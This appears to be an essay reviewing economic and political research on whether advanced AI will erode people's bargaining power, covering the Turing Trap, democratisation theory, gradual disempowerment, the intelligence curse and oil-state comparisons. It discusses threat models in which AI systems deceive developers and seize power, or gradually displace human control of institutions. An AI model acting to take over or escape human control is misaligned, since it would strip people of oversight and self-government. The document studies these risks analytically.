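Brynjolfsson wanted to remove the incentives that he thought pushed technology too far towards automation, not to slow technology down. Researchers like to copy human skills because they know those skills are possible. Managers find it easier to use a machine for an existing task than to redesign the business. And in 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, the government collects much more tax from the first company and its staff.

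He proposed taxing labour and capital equally, or even taxing labour less, and paying for more training. He also wanted researchers to replace tests of imitation with benchmarks for things that no human can do. Broad incentives would influence thousands of separate business decisions, much as a carbon tax does, so officials would not have to decide which inventions count as augmentation. That is often hard to tell. A tractor replaces some farm labour but, at least for a while, needs a driver.

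Brynjolfsson thought augmentation would also create more wealth than automation. Suppose the mythical Greek inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and plenty of the goods they already made, such as clay pots, but their living standards and health would have been far below modern levels, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. New goods also brought new work, and about 60 percent of people are now in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

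This is a good argument for inventing new things, but new demand does not guarantee work for people, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own horse comparison had shown. Korinek raised a version of this problem at Brookings. Automating some steps of a process makes the people who do the remaining steps more valuable, until the last step is automated and they are no longer needed. He suggested that because human abilities are finite, the trap might be unavoidable in the long run.

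Brynjolfsson largely agreed. He expected people to remain indispensable for "a few decades", after which society would need institutions that gave them political and bargaining power even though they were no longer indispensable. He called this a big challenge, though not one for 2022 or even 2030, and did not say what these institutions would look like.

Chess offers a discouraging precedent, because augmentation there turned out to be a stage on the way to automation. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of humans and computers played better than computers alone. Then the programs improved so much that their human partners lost their value, according to the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018).

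Whether the same will happen to work in general depends on whether any essential task remains that only people can do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) assumes that none will. It represents output under AGI as

$Y = A F(K, L + M)$

where $A$ is the level of technology and $M$ stands for machines that do the same work as labour. Labour became valuable after the Industrial Revolution because it was the scarce input, and in this formula anyone who needs more of it can add machines instead.

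*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes the opposite, that at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. If output depends on cognitive and physical work as it depends on capital and labour in the first economy above, labour keeps a fixed share of income however much computing power there is, and a total strike would still stop all production. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also expects people to remain necessary, because someone has to set goals for AI systems, check their work and accept liability for it.

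Both of these more hopeful papers depend on a limit to what machines can do, and there is no guarantee that the limit will hold. The case for checking is also weaker if only a small group of experts can tell whether an AI system has done its work properly, because they will have leverage and most other people won't. Brynjolfsson's remedy could therefore delay the problem of AI that can do nearly everything, perhaps for a long time, but it does not solve it.

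### Earlier warnings about democracy

Other writers had already asked what people's loss of economic value would do to democracy. Several drew on a theory by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson about why elites accept democracy. In this theory, elites compare what they would likely lose under democracy, mainly through redistribution, with what they would lose by suppressing the people demanding it. They accept democracy when suppression looks worse for them.

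In 2016 Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk argued in The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* that automation would give the rich more reason to suppress the rest of the population and make it easier to do so. Inequality would grow, so the rich would have more to lose from voters. Suppression would become easier because drones and surveillance systems could replace many of the soldiers and police officers whose loyalty rulers have always worried about. A general strike would matter less if robots kept the economy running, and the rest of the population would become "dispensable" to the rich.

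Drutman and Mounk proposed large-scale redistribution to preserve a middle class, but warned that elites would become better able to block it over time. Brynjolfsson's later objection adds to the difficulty, because people would have to keep defending redistribution after winning it.

Harari used the idea to explain the 2016 votes for Brexit and Donald Trump. In Russia and China, he wrote, the revolutionaries had no say in politics even though the economy could not run without them. Many supporters of Brexit and Trump still had a political voice but feared that the economy was ceasing to need them. "It is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation," he concluded. He gave no evidence that the voters themselves saw it that way.

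The most careful version was *Is democracy a fad?*, published in February 2021 by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance. Garfinkel (2021) began by noting that states have existed for about five thousand years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Many social trends have lasted two hundred years and then reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece.

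He then used Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to explain why democracy spread when it did. Before industrialisation, elites lived off land, which farmers could easily divide among themselves, so elites had good reason to fear giving farmers the vote. Industrialisation made democracy less threatening to elites and made refusing it more dangerous. Garfinkel thought that full automation would reverse much of this:

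| What industrialisation did | What full automation could do |
| --- | --- |
| Reduced income gaps, so people demanded less redistribution | Create a huge class living on welfare alongside people living on investments |
| Moved wealth into factories, which are harder than land to divide and easier to relocate | Make redistribution simpler and less disruptive, so people demand more of it |
| Made educated workers valuable, so elites gained from public schools | Remove elites' economic reason to pay for popular programmes |
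| Brought people together in cities, where crowds could threaten governments | Let machines put down protests |
| Made states depend on mass armies, whose soldiers could rebel or refuse to serve | Make refusing to serve useless as a form of pressure |
| Made unrest more damaging to the economy | Make strikes useless too |

Garfinkel acknowledged that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm, and that this one leaves many historical cases unexplained and ignores culture. He also thought many of the economic changes that had helped democracy would last, because rich countries are unlikely to deindustrialise. He would still bet against democracy in the long run, mostly because it has been so rare.

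That historical argument is weaker than it sounds. Garfinkel gave examples of trends that reversed and others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, that have lasted far longer, but he did not count how often each happens. The economic argument also has a gap. Elites who no longer have a reason to grant democracy still have to overthrow it where it already exists, and Garfinkel did not explain how.

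Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, was more optimistic about rich countries for roughly this reason. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), he agreed that companies that need few workers may resist paying for health care and education, and that AI helps governments watch their opponents. But he argued that no democracy with an income per person above $10,000 had collapsed between 1800 and 2007, and that politicians who want to win elections have to respond when voters are in trouble.

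The record is impressive, but all of those rich democracies also needed most of their citizens to work, so it cannot show whether wealth or that need protected them. Boix himself thought AI would most likely leave highly skilled people in work, and his optimism depended on politicians remaining accountable to the public. He worried that they might not. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households provided 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent by 2012.

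### Why the debate moved after 2022

The argument about bargaining power predates ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson circulated his essay in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released the chatbot, and his conversation with Korinek took place about four weeks before the release. After the release, people expected the argument to matter sooner.

In 2021 Garfinkel cited a survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to be able to do everything people can within the next century and a half. In late 2022 Brynjolfsson expected this to take decades, although he mentioned that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had talked about 2029 as the date when machines would do most of what humans can. By 2025 economists were treating AI that can do all paid work as an ordinary subject for modelling. That September the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, held a workshop on "transformative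 AI", where Hitzig and Brynjolfsson presented their model of knowledge and control. Restrepo wrote his paper for a related volume edited by Ajay Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

The timing suggests that ChatGPT and its successors caused much of this shift by letting anyone watch a computer do work that Frey and Osborne had considered safe. But people close to the technology were impressed even before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson told Korinek that he had used a language model to help write his comments on a conference paper nearly two years earlier, and he thought such models might be as important as the deep-learning revolution of the previous decade. After ChatGPT's release, Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023) still maintained in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* that AI's economic effects depended on choices people had yet to make.

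The ambitions of AI companies probably mattered as well, though they were not new. OpenAI's 2018 charter had already defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and after 2022 the goal of building it became easier to take seriously. That goal conflicts with Brynjolfsson's remedy, which requires developers to prefer augmentation. A company pursuing it is trying to build a substitute for most workers, and a modest change in tax rates seems unlikely to deter it.

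The third likely cause is that researchers from AI safety, a field concerned with keeping advanced AI under human control, joined the debate. Their worries had already come up in the economic debate before ChatGPT. Korinek told Brynjolfsson that he saw a close connection between the Turing Trap and the warnings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that AI systems might take over, gradually or suddenly. Brynjolfsson agreed that this was a serious problem, though not the most immediate one.

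Some of the same people appear in both phases of the debate. Brynjolfsson, the clearest case, helped start the discussion of lost jobs in 2011 and then moved it towards power. Bostrom's connection is weaker. Frey and Osborne thanked him in their 2013 paper and cited his report with Anders Sandberg on copying a human brain into a computer. Frey and Osborne thought this unlikely within a decade or two, but expected a vast effect on employment if it ever happened.

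Frey and Osborne also cited work by the computer scientist David Duvenaud and his colleagues, which had automated the design of statistical models, as an example of a machine doing a creative task. Twelve years later Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Frey and Osborne were interested in what his program could do, not in any view he held about power, so the citation does not show that the earlier debate led him to the later one.

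## Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse

Until 2025, most research on catastrophic risks from AI concerned either misuse, such as engineered pandemics, or an AI system that deceives its developers and then seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control of their future without either of these, even if every AI system did roughly what its users asked. They make six claims:

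1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
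5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others, for example when companies spend their profits on changing the law.
6. The likely result is disempowerment. People could no longer command resources or influence what happens, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mainly on the second claim. People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, boycotting or striking, but they can exert implicit influence without intending to. For example, a government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its workers and keep them healthy, whatever they vote for. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

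The two kinds are harder to separate than this suggests. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. A vote counts by law, whether or not the voter has a job. So the argument applies directly to strikes but needs a further step to explain why governments would stop heeding votes.

### An economy that needs little human work

Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US gross domestic product, and most consumers get their money by working. People can reliably buy coffee because other people earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it. If AI does that work, wages shrink, and businesses start producing for whoever has the money instead.

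Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms in this direction even if their managers would rather keep their staff. Payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules apply to human workers but not to software. The expectation of automation adds to the pressure, because students have less reason to learn a skill they expect machines to take over, and employers have less reason to teach it. As a result, there are fewer skilled people to compete with the machines when they arrive.

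This could end in relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable or even grow richer through investments or government payments, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Restrepo's model of AGI supports the relative version and helps show what the absolute version would require. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. Machines eventually do bottleneck work of every kind, though people may still work alongside them. In simplified notation, output becomes

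$Y = A(Q + H) + N$

where $Q$ is computing power, $H$ is the computing power it would take to replace the people who compete with machines, $A$ is the output from each unit of computing, and $N$ is what people produce in supplementary work that nobody has automated. $Q$ grows without limit while $H$ and $N$ do not, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform $10^{54}$ operations a second. Ten billion human brains, at the upper estimate he uses, would manage $10^{28}$.

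Restrepo bases his expectation that total wages will hold up on a thought experiment in which some workers set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they could earn more there than outside, moving people into the zone would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have done so. Total wages therefore cannot fall below their old level, although some workers may lose badly. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if the zone also needs other scarce resources, the kind Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise, though rents help only people who own something to rent out.

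A falling labour share can also go with rising wages well before AGI. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the fact that the average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour:

$w = \lambda \times \dfrac{Y}{L}$

If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 50 percent while output per hour rises by 30 percent, the hourly wage rises by about 8 percent (0.50 × 1.30 = 0.65, against 0.60). Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that labour's share is above that level in all 12 rich countries they studied, and that the decline in the US share accounted for about 16 percent of the country's real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

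The result concerns only average wages, so some workers can still lose. It also assumes that new technology caused the decline. If companies instead used market power to take a larger share, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall.

Higher wages would not restore workers' leverage either, because workers can become better paid and easier to replace at the same time. The earlier example of a strike in an automated economy illustrates this kind of relative disempowerment.

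### How far labour's share has fallen

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Some other statistics give a much lower figure, and it is easy to mistake the difference for a sudden fall.

The figures differ because they count different people's income. The 60 percent figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international database that includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Other statistics count only employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income. Suppose a country's total income is 100, employees receive 50, and the self-employed receive 14, of which 9 is payment for their work and 5 is a return on their shops and tools. Labour's share is 59 percent by the first method and 50 percent by the second. Using gross domestic income instead of GDP as the total makes little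 difference, since both measure the same production.

Each measure is therefore best compared only with its own past. Even then, the record is less steady than Kulveit and colleagues suggested. The Penn World Table series for the United States begins only in 1950. Autor and Kausik cite government figures in which labour's share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. That decline predates ChatGPT, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of dominant firms as well as technology.

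### A state that lives on AI profits

Besides taxpayers and soldiers, states need officials and judges to apply the law, and any of these people can refuse. Some historical evidence suggests that this dependence won people rights. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research showing that most European laws granting universal suffrage came around the time of major wars, when governments needed large armies and the taxes to pay for them. Von Knebel warns that there are few cases to study and many other possible causes.

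If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the problem of lost wages. But people then depend on a government that no longer needs their money, and so has lost one of its main reasons to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues write that the state would have "gained economic leverage over humans". They use the term shifting the burden for this reliance on the state to make up for what the economy no longer gives people.

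Each failure could also make the others worse. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that makes replacing people seem normal, which would bring them more profit. People who get their news and companionship from AI systems might find it harder to organise against this. A government that regulated those systems would gain power over what its citizens hear.

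Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent because it spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed and restricted tobacco, so the example also shows institutions correcting one another. They claim only that institutions' influence on one another does not automatically protect people. They do not estimate how strong the harmful effects would be compared with the corrections, so their conclusion is plausible but far from established.

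The most obvious reply is that people would still have the vote. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that voters could tax AI-run businesses and share out the money, keep AI out of critical sectors, or allow an AI-run business to grow only if it had a good record.

Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated this. They expect elections to continue but to matter less, as politicians come to rely on AI systems to advise them and write their laws. Companies also have a strong reason to evade rules that cost them a lot of money, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. These points explain why voters might achieve less, but not why a government would ignore them altogether. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them. Pensioners are an imperfect test, though, because working people pay for these pensions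 and expect to draw one themselves.

People also cannot be sure of keeping the vote. von Knebel cites a study finding that only a fifth of democracies that had begun to turn autocratic avoided a breakdown. This weakens the reply, but it also weakens the theory behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, because most of these democracies broke down even though their governments still needed workers and soldiers.

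### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) raises a similar worry by comparing AGI to oil. A rentier state lives on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its people's work, so it gains little by making them more productive. Drago and Laine expect AGI to put most governments and companies in this position.

Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and because they can threaten those organisations' power through votes or revolt. Silicon Valley technology companies have offered free meals and laundry because skilled staff could leave for a competitor. States build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. If AI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that parents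 may well want them, but the government would no longer have an economic reason to pay for the schools.

Their evidence from oil states is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services, and its child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute such differences to how much rulers fear an uprising. Drago and Laine think that AI surveillance and armed drones would remove that fear. Von Knebel raises the possibility that rebels could get the drones too, in which case the fear might persist.

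Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and religion. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over time, some from the nineteenth century, and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this might be true before the 1970s but not since about 1980. During the 1970s, many governments took control of oil income that foreign companies used to keep.

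If Andersen and Ross are right, how well the comparison fits depends on who collects the money. It would fit best where the state owns or heavily taxes AI companies, as it would have to do to pay everyone an income. Where the companies keep most of the profit, the danger would come more from them than from the state.

Norway is the best-known exception. Its government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, yet the country remains a strong democracy, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to Norway having a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

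This is more encouraging than Drago and Laine allow. Many of the countries where AI companies are growing are already democracies, so on this evidence they should resemble Norway more than Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine also suggest that the curse will have begun when government revenue looks like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but this warning sign is less useful if it also appears in a healthy democracy like Norway. However, Norway still needs its people to work, and most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil. No oil state has been able to do without nearly all human labour, so even the best research on oil cannot show what would happen under AGI.

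### Remedies and the time they need

Drago and Laine propose three kinds of remedy. The first is to avert catastrophes, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to repair insecure software. They fear that a disaster would lead governments to put all advanced AI under one authority, which would bring on the curse.

They also want to diffuse AI by building tools that make people more productive, cheap models that run on people's own computers and, later, AI agents that each work for one person. Finally, they want to democratise institutions through campaign finance reform, faster courts and perhaps a public fund that owns shares in automated companies.

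Diffusion matters most to them because it would preserve a reason to invest in people. They expect laws alone to weaken once that reason has gone. They admit that diffusion cannot last forever. A personal agent would earn its owner much only if the owner contributed something scarce, such as local knowledge or good judgement. Otherwise the income would tend to go to whoever owned the most computing power, and the remedy would again depend on redistribution.

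The time available depends partly on how quickly organisations change. Drago and Laine expected companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then replace people further up, and the payroll data on young workers are consistent with the first step. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, argue that its effects will spread as fast as people and organisations adapt, and warn that high benchmark scores are a poor guide to its usefulness in real work. They recommend making society more resilient, which is similar to Drago and Laine's first remedy.

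This is a good reason to doubt that most people will lose their leverage within a few years. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which does not depend on sudden change. Organisations adapt slowly partly because the people in them have habits, doubts and jobs to protect, and these slow adaptation less as AI takes over more of their decisions.

### Who would hold the power

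Drago and Laine mostly fear the people who would gain power from AI. In their account, governments, AI companies and the owners of land and energy become richer and stronger, and humans probably remain in charge of them, "at least for a while". Kulveit and colleagues think that even these leaders may lose control. A chief executive who overrules the company's AI systems may lose business to one who does not, and a minister may be unable to judge a policy that only AI systems can check. Economic activity could then gradually come to serve ends that nobody chose.

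This difference affects which remedies would work. If a small group holds the power, others can try to break up its companies, tax its wealth or vote it out, but if competition between automated organisations is driving events, new owners would face the same pressures as the old ones. Owning shares would also protect people less than Brynjolfsson and McAfee hoped, because shareholders might receive dividends without being able to direct the business.

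The proposal by Arbel and colleagues falls between the two cases. They want the law to recognise companies that AI systems run and humans own, so that courts can trace harm to a responsible owner and take the company's assets. An owner who disliked what the AI managers were doing could close the company and keep the money. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or serving as executives or directors, to keep people in charge. But the ban would not stop a human director from approving whatever the software recommends.

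Wealth and income data could show whether the gap between a few owners and everyone else was growing, but not whether those owners were still making the decisions. To measure that, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without human supervision.
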